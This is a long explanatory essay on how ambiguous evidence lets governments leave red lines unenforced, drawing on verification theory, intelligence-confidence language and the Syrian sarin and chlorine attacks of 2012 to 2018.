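# Ambiguous evidence of crossing as a reason red lines go unenforced

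## What must be shown before a red line counts as crossed?

In international politics, a red line is a declared limit on another state's conduct, backed by a stated or implied threat of consequences for crossing it. The phrase took on this meaning in the 1970s. Two of its best-known uses date from 2012, when President Barack Obama warned the Syrian government about chemical weapons and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the United Nations that Iran's uranium enrichment needed a limit. A red line also implies a promise not to punish a state that stays behind it. A 2025 proposal would apply red lines to artificial intelligence, with sabotage of a rival's project as the punishment.

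A red line is a conditional threat, so a government has to carry it out only once someone establishes that the other side has crossed. A government that would rather not act can therefore maintain the threat while questioning whether the crossing happened. Sometimes this is right, because the evidence is poor and a mistaken strike would kill people over something that never happened, but sometimes the doubt is merely convenient. Telling these cases apart requires knowing exactly what is in doubt.

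### Four kinds of dispute

Suppose a state warns its neighbour that it will bomb the neighbour's naval base if the neighbour mines the strait between them. A tanker then blows up in the strait. The neighbour says the cargo caught fire, and the burnt hull is consistent with either a cargo fire or a mine. This is an occurrence dispute, a disagreement about whether the act took place. If divers then bring up pieces of a mine, the neighbour may concede that a mine sank the ship but blame rebels who had raided one of its depots. The disagreement is now an attribution dispute, about who committed the act.

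The neighbour might instead admit that it laid the devices, but say that they are listening buoys with a small charge inside to deter thieves and that no sailor would call them mines. This is a classification dispute, in which both sides agree on the act but disagree about whether the wording of the red line covers it. The warning might also have been about a quantity, such as that the neighbour must never own enough mines to close the strait. If spies estimate the stock at anywhere from 200 to 900 mines, and the admirals cannot agree whether closing the strait would take 400 or 800, the governments have a measurement dispute, which is about how far the other side has moved along a continuous scale.

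More evidence, such as a fragment of casing or an intercepted telephone call, may end a dispute about occurrence or attribution. It cannot end one about classification, because the answer depends on what the declaring government meant, or on what it now chooses to say it meant. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (1991), the game theorist Barry O'Neill draws the same distinction for arms-control treaties, separating uncertainty about the facts of compliance from fuzziness in the treaty's language. Measurement disputes involve both problems, since they require a count of the mines and a decision about how many are too many.

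A government that wants to act also has to prevail on occurrence, attribution and classification, while opponents of action need to win on only one. If officials are 90 per cent sure that a mine exploded, 90 per cent sure that the neighbour laid it if one did, and 90 per cent sure that the warning covered it if so, they are only about 73 per cent sure of a crossing. If they bomb a naval base in response, there is more than one chance in four that the neighbour had not crossed the line.

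Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, describes how American officials counted Soviet missiles and warheads for decades during the Cold War but could not agree whether the Soviet Union had approached or crossed a line that endangered the United States, because they used different standards. Doves asked whether enough American bombers and submarines would survive a surprise attack to strike back, while hawks asked which side would hold the advantage in a nuclear war. When searches for Soviet cheating found nothing, some hawks took this as a sign of skilful concealment. The dispute faded after Moscow accepted on-site inspections in a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and agreed in 1991 to reduce its land-based missiles. Those steps changed American minds about Soviet aims, although Lebovic notes that the structure of the Soviet nuclear force had not changed significantly.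 If he is right, some disputes that seem to be about numbers are really about intentions, and better measurement would not settle them.

### How the drawing of a line creates doubt

Part of the problem starts with the government that declares the red line. In 2017 the political scientists Dan Altman and Nicholas Miller proposed a theory of how states challenge red lines, which they applied mainly to nuclear programmes. They argue that a line can be arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable, and that each flaw exposes it to a different kind of challenge.

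A red line is arbitrary if the point it marks does not differ in any important way from the points on either side. A limit of 5,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, would be arbitrary, but a ban on all centrifuges would not, because having none is clearly different from having some. If the challenger installs 5,050 and then 5,200, a war over the latest addition never looks sensible. Strategists call this salami slicing. It can work even when everyone knows the exact count, because the declaring government holds back when each crossing is so small.

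An incomplete red line lets a state reach the outcome the line was meant to prevent by another route. If a government forbids a state to extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel but forgets to forbid uranium enrichment, that state can build a bomb with enriched uranium, and the government will have no crossing to prove.

Doubt about whether a line has been crossed comes mainly from imprecision and unverifiability. When the wording is vague, a challenger can act in the grey area and defend its own reading. This leads to disputes about classification, or about measurement if the line refers to a scale without naming a point on it. Hymans and Gratias compare two versions of the Western line against Iran. Obama's ruled out an Iranian nuclear weapon, while Netanyahu's ruled out a nuclear weapons capability. They argue that Netanyahu's wording implicitly treats a "significant quantity" of highly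 enriched uranium as essentially equivalent to a bomb. The same stockpile could therefore breach his line but not Obama's. An unverifiable line may be clearly worded but concern something the declaring government cannot reliably observe. The challenger crosses in secret and denies it, which leads to disputes about occurrence, attribution, or how far a hidden programme has advanced.

A red line that is easy to verify can still have other flaws. Jacques Hymans argues that a nuclear test is the best place to draw the line between states with the bomb and states without it, because a test is hard to mistake and earlier signs of progress are hard to read. Lebovic finds much of this persuasive but notes objections. Israel acquired a nuclear stockpile without ever having tested a weapon, so a line drawn at testing doesn't catch every state with the bomb. India described its 1974 explosion as peaceful,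 and other governments reacted far more mildly than they did to its military test in 1998. Even with no doubt that the 1974 device had exploded, governments could still argue about whether to call it a weapons test.

These flaws come in degrees, and their presence proves little by itself. A state may cross a vague line for reasons unrelated to its vagueness. Altman and Powers (2022) point out in *When Redlines Fail* that an adversary can also simply ignore a red line. If it does so openly and the line still goes unenforced, ambiguous evidence cannot be the reason.

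### Two ways of being wrong

Evidence of a violation usually comes in degrees. O'Neill therefore thinks it is misleading to talk about arms control as if inspectors either "detect" a violation or do not, a habit O'Neill calls "detection-talk". Somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough, and may act on a crossing that did not happen (a false positive) or fail to act on one that did (a false negative). With the same monitoring equipment, a government that demands less evidence will miss fewer crossings but raise more false alarms, while one that demands more will raise fewer false alarms but miss more crossings.

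For this reason O'Neill objects to rating a monitoring system with a single figure. In 1979 Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, described a scale on which "high confidence" verification meant a 90 to 100 per cent chance of detecting a violation if there was one. An agency could reach 100 per cent by reporting a violation on any evidence at all, but it would then accuse every innocent state as well. A fair description needs at least two numbers, the chance of an accusation when the other side is guilty and the chance of one when it is innocent. Both change with the amount of evidence the government requires.

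Even people who agree about the evidence may disagree about the conclusion. What a reasonable observer should believe depends on the strength of the new evidence and on how likely a violation seemed beforehand. Probability theory combines the two in a simple rule:

odds of a violation after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the other side is guilty, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other side is innocent. Take evidence nine times as probable under guilt. An official who thought a violation as likely as not beforehand should now put it at 90 per cent. A colleague who had put it at 10 per cent should now say 50. Neither has made a mistake, and O'Neill stresses that prior beliefs of this kind need not be prejudice, since they may rest on real experience of the other side's goals and political culture.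 (How high the final figure must be before acting makes sense is a separate question, which depends on the costs of each error.)

O'Neill's main result, which follows from the same rule, is that better monitoring can leave a government less certain after a suspicious reading. A government might replace the system just described with one whose alarms are nineteen times as likely when the other side is cheating as when it is not. If the other side knows about the improvement and mostly stops cheating, the chance of a violation before any evidence might fall from 50 per cent to 5. An alarm from the new system would then put the chance of a violation at 50 per cent, whereas an alarm from the old system put it at 90. Ambiguity, by O'Neill's definition, is greatest at 50 per cent, but the government is better off because it faces far fewer violations. Ambiguous evidence therefore does not prove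 that monitoring is poor. It would also be unreasonable to demand that monitoring remove all doubt. O'Neill observed of the Reagan years that opponents of arms control could use such a demand to block worthwhile agreements.

### What "high confidence" means

Governments often announce a suspected crossing in the language of their intelligence agencies, which the public tends to misunderstand. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, sets the rules for this language. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015) distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is so, and each approved phrase has a range: "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 per cent, "likely" 55 to 80, "very likely" 80 to 95 and "almost certain" 95 to 99. Confidence depends on the basis for the judgement, including the quantity and quality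 of the sources and how well the analysts understand the subject. An analyst who has examined a coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 per cent. To prevent confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

The confusion has persisted despite the rule, and researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024) trace much of it to the directive that contains these standards, which did not define the confidence levels. The National Intelligence Council, which prepares the agencies' joint estimates, established the labels high, moderate and low and prints its own criteria in its products. Most agencies accept the three labels but disagree about the criteria for each. All of them look chiefly at the quality of the sources, and some also weigh the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the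 risk of deception. The researchers also doubt that confidence and likelihood can be separated as cleanly as the rule implies. They write that it would be nonsensical to call an invasion tomorrow almost certain and then admit to low confidence in that judgment. Senior officials who read the assessments have complained that they cannot tell what the levels mean. The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which preceded the invasion and turned out to be badly flawed, also contained confidence levels without explaining them.

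In a later estimate, American agencies judged "with high confidence" that Iranian military entities had been working to develop nuclear weapons until the autumn of 2003. *Looking at the Fine Print*, a Saylor Academy teaching text on intelligence writing, objects that the sentence gives no likelihood. Readers learn that the agencies trust their grounds for the judgment but have to guess how likely it is to be true.

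A legal standard of proof, by contrast, sets how sure a court must be before a particular consequence follows. In common-law countries, a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil claims succeed if they are more likely true than not. An event that analysts call "likely" would meet the civil standard but not the criminal one. "High confidence" alone meets neither, because it specifies no probability and triggers no consequence. A court also hears both parties and lets the accused contest the evidence, whereas an intelligence agency may be unable to show its best evidence to anyone outside the government without losing the source. The law fixes a court's standard before the trial, but a government with a red line generally sets its own, often without announcing it, and can raise it after the event.

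### After detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that even excellent evidence of a violation would not settle much. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he held that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the violator expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. He developed the point in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1961), writing that a state thinking of cheating will go ahead if it believes it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

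Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, recounts that Iklé found most of the possible reactions to a violation weak. People around the world soon forget a violation. The injured country may not want to endanger larger policies over something already done. It could restore the military position that would have existed without the agreement, but this does little to deter a cheat who fears nothing worse, since he gains if he is undetected and otherwise ends up where he began. To deter violations, the injured country has to go beyond restoration and accept the higher military spending and greater risk that follow. None of these obstacles depends on uncertainty about what happened. A government may know all it needs to know and still do nothing, so the presence of doubt in a case of inaction does not show that doubt was the cause.

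Iklé also thought that evidence must impress the public as authoritative and impartial to sustain support for penalties. A government can be right about a violation and still fail to persuade people. Roberts describes how Washington lost credit with its allies in the "Yellow Rain" affair, when the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia but failed to build support for the charge. The Clinton administration had little more success persuading critics that a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant it had bombed was making weapons. But Roberts thinks some allies must have found it more convenient to argue with the United States about the evidence than to join in punitive measures.

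## How did doubt about sarin attacks delay a response in Syria?

By August 2012, more than a year into Syria's civil war, President Bashar al-Assad's army was losing ground in the north and east. Intelligence reports suggested that it was moving parts of its chemical stockpile. On 20 August a journalist asked Obama whether he might use the American military to keep those weapons safe. According to the White House transcript, Obama said he had not ordered any military engagement, but that it would be a red line, and would change his calculus, if "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" started "moving around or being utilized". Shortly afterwards he repeated the warning without the words "a whole bunch" and spoke of "enormous consequences".

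Obama did not say how many weapons made "a whole bunch", or what he would do about them. Robert Ford, who was the American ambassador to Syria at the time, recalls in *Obama's hesitation in Syria*, an article for the magazine *Al Majalla*, that the remark shocked him. He knew that Obama did not want to use force there, and nobody at the State Department had ever drawn a red line. By the following spring, officials had restated the red line as any use of chemical weapons, or their transfer to terrorist groups. Moving shells between army depots no longer counted, and the quantity no longer seemed to matter.

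### The letter of 25 April 2013

In the spring of 2013 Washington received credible reports of chemical attacks at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, and at Saraqeb in Idlib province. The government and the rebels blamed each other for the Khan al-Asal attack. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Evidence of Syrian Sarin Use* notes that Britain, France, Israel and Qatar all alleged that somebody had used chemical weapons. On 24 April eight senators wrote to Obama to ask whether the Assad government had used them.

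The White House answered in a letter the next day. American intelligence agencies assessed "with varying degrees of confidence" that the Syrian government had used sarin, a nerve agent, on a small scale. They relied partly on "physiological samples", but the chain of custody was unclear, so the White House could not confirm how people had been exposed. On a White House (2013) conference call that afternoon, an unnamed official said that intelligence assessments were not sufficient on their own and that Obama needed "credible and corroborated facts" that gave "some degree of certainty". Later in the call, the official set a higher standard, saying the administration had to establish the facts "with certainty" and present information that was "airtight".

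It is hard to tell how sure the agencies were, because a confidence level does not give a probability and the agencies did not explain how theirs varied. When a reporter asked the press secretary, Jay Carney, what the agencies' wording meant, he did not define it, according to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jay Carney* (2013). Intelligence officials told NPR, for its report *White House: Evidence Syria Used Chemical Weapons* (2013), that sarin use was a "strong maybe" rather than a "slam dunk". Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, concluded from the same assessment that Syria had crossed the line. She and the White House apparently differed over how much proof to demand, since neither claimed to have evidence that the other lacked.

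Carney conceded that this was "not an airtight case" and refused to set a deadline for making it one. A reporter asked whether Syria was too chaotic for anyone ever to meet that standard, and the official on the call answered that investigators could still establish the facts with help from the UN, the British and the Syrian opposition. The official also said that nobody should mistake what the red line was: "It is when we firmly establish that there has been chemical weapons use". The official may have been speaking loosely. Taken literally, though, the statement means that the line isn't crossed until a government has firmly established chemical weapons use, so it would never be crossed if that government never finished its investigation.

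At this stage, who had used the sarin seemed less in doubt than whether it had been used. In the letter, the White House judged that any use would "very likely" have originated with the government, which still had custody of the weapons, and the official was "very skeptical" of blaming anyone else. Yet on 30 April Obama said of the weapons that "we don't know how they were used, when they were used, who used them" (White House transcript of *The President's News Conference*, 2013). He was now treating the question of who was responsible as open too, though he mentioned no evidence against the rebels. Perhaps he meant only that he could not yet prove the answers to others. He said that if he rushed to judgement without hard evidence, he might be unable to mobilise other countries behind whatever he did.

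Obama also softened the threat. He had called chemical weapons a "game changer", but now explained that this meant he would have to "rethink the range of options". News outlets interpreted his position differently. The Associated Press, in a report carried by PBS NewsHour as *Obama: US Still Not Sure Who Used Chemical Weapons in Syria* (2013), wrote that he strongly suggested he would consider military action if investigators confirmed the government's guilt. The Los Angeles Times, in *Obama's 'red line' on Syria grows softer* (2013), wrote that he was making it gradually clearer that he was far from embracing a military option.

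### Chain of custody

A chain of custody is the record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence between its collection and its testing. Police keep one for a blood sample so that a court can rule out a swap. Nobody kept such a record for the early Syrian samples. *Source: U.S. Couldn’t Nail Down Chemical Weapons Chain of Custody*, a *Foreign Policy* article republished by Brookings, reports that the blood took two weeks to reach Western hands and that officials could not say for sure who had handled it on the way.

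Even if the laboratory work was sound, a positive test can show only that a person came into contact with sarin, not where this happened or who released it. Rebels who wanted American help had an obvious motive to mislabel or contaminate a sample, and Ford recalls American experts warning that samples held by the opposition could be tampered with. The experts wanted an international team to visit the sites and examine the victims itself. Paul Walker, a former congressional adviser on armed services, told the Arms Control Association that any samples should be controlled and analysed by laboratories licensed by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons. He added that using laboratories in all five permanent member states of the UN Security Council could help bring in Russia and China.

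Investigators can partly make up for a broken chain of custody by collecting more samples, if different people handle them. Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that someone tampered with any given sample. If three samples travelled separately, the chance that all three were tampered with is 1 in 125. If the same few people carried all three, it may still be close to 1 in 5. The Syrian samples fell between these cases, because they came from different places but largely through the opposition. Intercepted conversations and satellite images did not have this weakness.

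### Iraq and the higher standard

American officials readily linked their caution to the Iraq war. Ten years earlier the Bush administration had gone to war on the claim that Saddam Hussein possessed weapons of mass destruction, but nobody ever found them. On the call of 25 April the official cited "our own history with intelligence assessments" as the reason for wanting certainty. Carney called the precedent significant and described intelligence assessments as "building blocks".

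Iraq could justify a higher standard of proof in two ways. American analysts had been badly wrong there about weapons of this kind, so a president had reason to discount what they told him. Iraq had also made other governments and the public unwilling to trust American intelligence, which is the problem Obama described on 30 April. A president who is privately convinced may still need evidence he can show to people who are not. Blood and soil samples with a documented history serve that purpose better than an intercepted call that has to stay secret.

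The comparison with Iraq was imperfect, however. The dispute in 2003 was about whether Iraq had the weapons at all. Few outsiders doubted that Syria had them in 2013, although its UN ambassador, Bashar Ja'afari, would say only that it would not use such weapons "if it possesses any". Equally strong evidence should therefore have left an official more certain about Syria than about Iraq.

### Who controlled the evidence

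The White House said the simplest way to establish the facts was a UN investigation on the ground, which needed Assad's permission. Syria had asked the UN to investigate the attack at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, which it blamed on the rebels. Ban Ki-moon, the UN secretary-general, wanted his team to investigate all the allegations, including one from Homs in December 2012, but Syria would admit the team only for Khan al-Asal. At the end of April the inspectors were still waiting in Cyprus, RFE/RL reported, while Ja'afari insisted that his government would receive them within 24 hours. Ford says Russia backed Syria's refusal for months.

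Assad could block the investigation that the American standard of proof required while presenting himself as the one who had asked for it. American officials could have counted his refusal as evidence of guilt, since an innocent government has more to gain from inspections, but not as proof. Saddam Hussein had also obstructed inspectors, and he turned out to have no stockpile. The delay also damaged the evidence. When the UN team reported on Khan al-Asal in December 2013, it had credible information that someone had used chemical weapons there. It could not independently verify this because it had no samples collected under a chain of custody and no first-hand information about how the agent was delivered.

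### How many deaths made a crossing?

Officials also disagreed about what counted as crossing the red line, which better blood samples could not have settled. Ford attended meetings at which members of the National Security Council held that small attacks with only a few casualties did not cross it, though nobody knew how many casualties would. In public, meanwhile, officials kept saying that any use was unacceptable. Ford wrote years later and had favoured strikes, so his account needs some caution, but the interpretation he describes fits Obama's original warning about "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons.

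There are also signs that Assad's side understood the advantage of small attacks. *Is Obama's Red Line a Green Light?*, a Brookings commentary from the spring of 2013, relies on second-hand testimony from unnamed, well-connected Syrians who knew senior security officers. They described plans to deliver gas over areas of about a square kilometre in districts that most civilians had already fled, partly to avoid American attention. They also said the government believed it had to test Obama's line. American intelligence later said the army used chemical weapons mainly to break stalemates over ground it had failed to take. Both explanations may be true. Whatever the motive, a small attack left fewer victims to test and made it easier for Washington to argue that the line was intact.

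### June: high confidence and more aid

On 13 June the White House announced that the agencies had high confidence that the Assad government had used chemical weapons, including sarin, on a small scale several times in the past year (*Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications Ben Rhodes*). The agencies estimated that 100 to 150 people had died in the attacks they had detected, in a war that had killed more than 90,000. They had no reliable reporting that the opposition had acquired or used such weapons.

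The gaps in the chain of custody remained, but an intelligence source told *Foreign Policy* that the number of incidents had grown. Western agencies had begun with at least three positive samples and now had at least twice as many, from several battle zones. The source thought it impossible that the opposition could be faking so many in so many places. Rhodes also cited reports of Syrian officials planning and carrying out the attacks. On the White House's *On-the-Record Conference Call by Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications*, he gave four examples, dated 19 March, 13 April, 14 May and 23 May. Two of the four took place after the April letter, so Syrian forces carried out further attacks while Washington waited for better proof, and those attacks supplied some of it.

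Obama had threatened that the use of chemical weapons would change his calculus, and Rhodes declared that it had. The United States would now give the opposition more aid, including direct military support for the Supreme Military Council, the rebel command that Washington backed. Rhodes would not list what the military support included, but Ford calls it the beginning of a programme of lethal aid. Obama had not decided to pursue a no-fly zone, which Rhodes said would carry "great and open-ended costs" without clearly improving the situation on the ground.

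Seven weeks passed between the letter and this announcement, and doubt about the evidence explains at least part of the delay. Doubt did not prevent every response, since Rhodes said the April assessment had already led to some increases in aid. It also cannot explain why Obama went no further than aid in June, when his own agencies had high confidence that Syria had crossed the line.

### Ghouta

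Early on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying nerve agent hit Ghouta, a belt of rebel-held suburbs around Damascus. The attack was far larger than any before it, and too large to dismiss as minor. American officials cited a humanitarian organisation's report that three hospitals had received about 3,600 patients with symptoms of nerve-agent exposure in under three hours. Few people outside the Syrian government and its allies doubted that a chemical attack had happened. The argument was now mainly about who had done it, with Syria and Russia accusing the rebels of gassing their own side.

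Three Western governments published their findings within a few days. Britain published the letter that Jon Day, chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), sent to the prime minister with the *JIC assessment of 27 August on Reported Chemical Weapons use in Damascus*. The White House released its *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government’s Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013) on 30 August. The French government followed with *Syria/Syrian chemical programme* (2013), which AFP summarised in *French Intel Says ‘Massive Use’ Of Chemical Weapons By Syria Regime*.

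| Government | Deaths | Judgement on responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (Day) | At least 350 | "Highly likely" that the Syrian government did it; not possible for the opposition on this scale |
| United States (White House) | 1,429, including at least 426 children | High confidence that the Syrian government did it; an opposition attack "highly unlikely" |
| France (AFP) | At least 281; up to 1,500 plausible | Only the Syrian government could have ordered and carried it out |

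The death tolls conflict less than they seem to, because the French and British figures are minimums. French analysts counted 281 bodies in videos and judged reports of up to 1,500 dead to be consistent with such heavy use of sarin. Only Washington gave an exact total, 1,429, which it described as preliminary. It did not explain how it had reached that figure, which made the figure easy for sceptics to attack. The difference between the tolls did not affect whether Syria had crossed the red line.

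The agencies also reached their verdicts in different ways, as The Trench, a website on chemical and biological weapons, showed in *We all fall down*. British analysts dealt only with the attack and its aftermath. They argued largely by elimination, saying that the rebels could not have done it, that the government had used chemical weapons at least 14 times before, and that "some intelligence" suggested its guilt. French analysts gave a long account of Syria's chemical weapons programme. American analysts said that chemical weapons personnel were making preparations from 18 August onwards in the suburb of Adra, near a site for mixing agents such as sarin. They also cited rocket launches from government territory and an intercepted conversation in which a senior official confirmed the use of chemical weapons and worried that UN inspectors would find evidence.

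The three governments' agreement was weaker evidence than three independent assessments would have been. Day wrote that the JIC had worked with the Americans, whereas the French drew mostly on their own sources. The case was still much stronger than in April, when the official on the call had declined even to describe the samples. Washington now admitted publicly that it could listen to Syrian commanders, a disclosure that Ford calls exceptionally rare.

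Day had high confidence in every judgement except the Syrian government's precise motive for launching so large an attack while UN inspectors were in the country. The Americans suggested that the government was frustrated by its army's failure to clear the suburbs. Their published timeline also puts the launches about 90 minutes before the first social media reports at 2:30 a.m., although a rocket of this kind lands almost at once. People may simply have tended to the injured before going online, but the White House did not explain the delay.

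Outside investigators strengthened the case in September. Human Rights Watch examined rocket remains, witness accounts and medical symptoms, and found that they strongly suggested the government was responsible. The UN inspectors, whom Assad had admitted to the sites after some delay, reported on 16 September. According to the *Statement by National Security Advisor Susan E. Rice on the UN's Report* (2013), they had collected surface-to-surface rockets and dozens of soil, environmental and biomedical samples that tested positive for signs of sarin. Washington had wanted such evidence, gathered independently by a neutral team, since the spring. But the inspectors' mandate did not include deciding who was responsible, so even if they settled whether sarin had been used, Russia could still blame the rebels.

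### The strike that did not come

Jeffrey Goldberg reported in *The Atlantic* in 2016 that, in the week Obama was deciding how to respond, James Clapper interrupted the president's morning briefing to warn him that the intelligence on sarin was robust but not a "slam dunk". Clapper, the director of national intelligence, deliberately chose the phrase that George Tenet, who led the CIA before the Iraq war, had used to assure President Bush of the case against Saddam Hussein. Goldberg writes that the visit unsettled Obama. Clapper's caution is still compatible with the public finding of high confidence a few days later, which the White House described as the strongest position its agencies could take "short of confirmation".

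Doubt was more visible in London. On 29 August the prime minister, David Cameron, asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle, but said he could not be completely certain who was responsible. A Labour amendment requiring compelling evidence of the Syrian government's guilt failed, and then Cameron's motion was defeated by 285 votes to 272. Members repeatedly brought up Iraq during the debate. Britain ruled out taking part in military action, the BBC reported in *Syria conflict: Key documents*, even though it had just published its finding that Assad was very probably guilty.

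On 31 August, in *On The Use of Chemical Weapons by Syrian Government*, Obama (2013) called the case against Assad powerful, rather than citing doubt as he had before. According to Ford, Obama said he was willing to strike without UN approval and believed he could do so without Congress, but wanted Congress to vote first. Ford had expected him to announce the attack.

In the debates that followed, Ford found that members of Congress mostly questioned what a strike would achieve. The administration promised a short, limited strike, and many members doubted that it would be enough to deter Assad. Others feared that it might bring him down and leave Syria to jihadists. The White House came to believe that at most a quarter of the House of Representatives would vote in favour. Neither chamber held a vote, and Obama settled for a Russian-backed agreement under which Syria was to give up its chemical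 weapons.

In April Obama had said that he lacked the facts on how, when and by whom sarin had been used. By the end of August his government had published answers to all three questions, but no strike followed. The intelligence judgements on scattered small attacks in June and on Ghouta were both labelled "high confidence", so the label did not show how much had changed.

### The dispute over the rockets

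The best-known challenges to the American account came after Obama had shelved the strike, so they cannot have influenced that decision. In "Whose Sarin?", an article in the *London Review of Books* in December 2013, the American journalist Seymour Hersh cited unnamed officials who said that the administration had used intelligence selectively. He reported that it had left out warnings that the Nusra Front, a jihadist rebel group, could make sarin. He also reported that secret sensors near Syria's chemical depots had given no alarm before the attack. In a second article in April 2014, he suggested that Turkey had helped rebels stage the attack to draw America into the war.

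Richard Lloyd, a former UN weapons inspector, and Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more testable argument in January 2014. They studied the rocket that had struck eastern Ghouta, an improvised weapon with a wide, blunt canister of sarin fixed to a much thinner motor. They calculated that the canister's drag limited the rocket's range to about two kilometres. Lloyd and Postol concluded that nobody could have fired these rockets from the heart of the government-held area on a map published by the White House, or even from that area's eastern edge. Postol said he no longer knew who was responsible.

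Their estimate of the range has held up fairly well. Åke Sellström, who led the UN inspectors, had already said in December that two kilometres was a fair guess. This undermined a popular reconstruction that traced the flight paths back to a Republican Guard base much further away. But a short range only limits where the launchers could have stood. Blaming the rebels would also require showing that government troops held no ground within two kilometres of the targets. Eliot Higgins, a British blogger who tracked weapons through online videos, found footage that he argued put government forces within that distance. He also found videos of government forces using the same type of rocket, but none of rebels using it. The calculation also does not apply to western Ghouta, where inspectors found the remains of a standard artillery rocket with a much longer range.

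Dan Kaszeta, a chemical weapons specialist, objected to Hersh that making so much sarin would have required a large and expensive operation, and there was no sign that the rebels had one. Later laboratory work supports him. Reuters reported in January 2018, citing unnamed diplomats and scientists, that laboratories working for the OPCW had compared the Ghouta samples with chemicals that Syria surrendered in 2014 and found matching markers. To have carried out the attack, rebels would have had to obtain sarin from the government's supply or copy its recipe closely, then fire it in government-type rockets at two separate rebel areas in one night. Lloyd and Postol exposed a real weakness in the published American case, but the evidence still points strongly to Assad's forces.

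## Why did most chlorine attacks in Syria bring no military response?

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile as part of the deal that replaced an American strike. Crews finished destroying the stockpile offshore in August 2014, but by then Syrian helicopters had been dropping chlorine on rebel-held towns for months. *Nowhere to Hide*, a Global Public Policy Institute study (Schneider and Lütkefend 2019), counts at least 43 such attacks in three months of 2014, after rebels threatened to cut the highway between Damascus and Aleppo. The attacks continued for four years, and only one, on the town of Douma in April 2018, led other countries to strike Syria.

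### Listed and unlisted chemicals

Armies used chlorine gas in the First World War, but today its main uses are in purifying water and making plastics, paper and medicines. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers such substances through its general purpose criterion, which bans chemicals according to their intended use. The definition of chemical weapons in the OPCW's published text begins with "Toxic chemicals and their precursors, except where intended for purposes not prohibited". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and domestic riot control. A cylinder of chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon once a soldier takes it to drop on a village.

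The treaty also has lists, called schedules, of chemicals that inspectors monitor. Sarin is on them and chlorine is not. The treaty's definitions say that the schedules exist for verification, so leaving a chemical off them does not permit anyone to use it as a weapon. It does make the chemical easy to keep. Chlorine was not part of the 2013 disarmament deal, as WHYY's *More than 300 chemical attacks launched during Syrian Civil War, study says* points out, because Syria also needed it for peaceful purposes. (Strictly, Syria should have declared any chlorine it had already set aside for bombs.)

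The State Department said in 2014 that chlorine attacks would violate the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 6 March 2015 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2209, an American draft that condemned the use of chlorine as a weapon in Syria. According to the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2209 (2015), Security Council Condemns Use of Chlorine Gas* (2015), the Council signalled that it would act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows sanctions and military force, if anyone used such weapons again. AP reported that OPCW fact-finders had concluded "with a high degree of confidence" that chlorine had killed 13 people in three villages, but had not said who was to blame. Fourteen members voted for the resolution, and Venezuela abstained because it thought the text prejudged the OPCW's investigation.

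Ten days later, Syrian helicopters dropped chlorine on the towns of Sarmin and Qmenas, and the Council did not carry out its threat. On 14 May a reporter asked Obama whether he would use force if investigators confirmed that Assad had used chemical weapons again. In the White House's *Remarks by President Obama in Press Conference after GCC Summit*, Obama replied that chlorine "historically, has not been listed as a chemical weapon", but that its use in bombs "can be considered a prohibited use of that particular chemical". He said that if he got that confirmation, he would work with the OPCW and ask Assad's patrons, such as Russia, to stop the attacks.

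Obama was right about the schedules, and he then gave a hesitant version of the general purpose criterion. He did not claim that chlorine attacks were legal, but he no longer threatened force, even implicitly, as Rudaw noted at the time. Wissam Tarif of the campaign group Avaaz called the statement a green light for more attacks, in a report quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chemical Warfare in Syria Continues, Unpunished*.

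The dispute over how to classify chlorine was unusual because the Chemical Weapons Convention clearly covers its use as a weapon, and Washington accepted this. It was unclear whether the red line covered it too. In 2013 officials had said the line applied to any use of chemical weapons, which would include chlorine. Obama never said chlorine was excluded, but he spoke as if Syria had already satisfied the red line by handing over its stockpile, which left chlorine to investigators and diplomats.

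### Why chlorine is hard to prove

Chlorine leaves little or no trace in the human body, and its symptoms, such as coughing and breathlessness, have many other causes in a town under bombardment. Schneider and Lütkefend describe medical workers who mistook the victims of ordinary explosions for gas casualties. The gas also disperses quickly in hot weather. In allAfrica's *Sudan's Military Is Accused of Using Chlorine Bombs*, the chemical weapons researcher Anneleen van der Meer says this makes it useful to an army that wants to cause panic without being detected.

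Even good samples of chlorine do little to identify the attacker. Laboratories could compare the sarin from Ghouta with the chemicals Syria had surrendered, but chlorine was available to every side in the war. In 2012 the Nusra Front had seized a chlorine plant east of Aleppo with about 400 tons on site, according to the Syrian government. Investigators therefore had to work out how the gas had been delivered. The bombs weighed an estimated 350 to 400 kilograms, too much for the rebels' small drones, and experts believed that only helicopters could drop them. Rebels had captured 15 helicopters at one airbase, nine of them thought to be usable, but investigators found no evidence that they had flown any at the times and places of the attacks. Syria's air defences would also very probably have detected such a flight.

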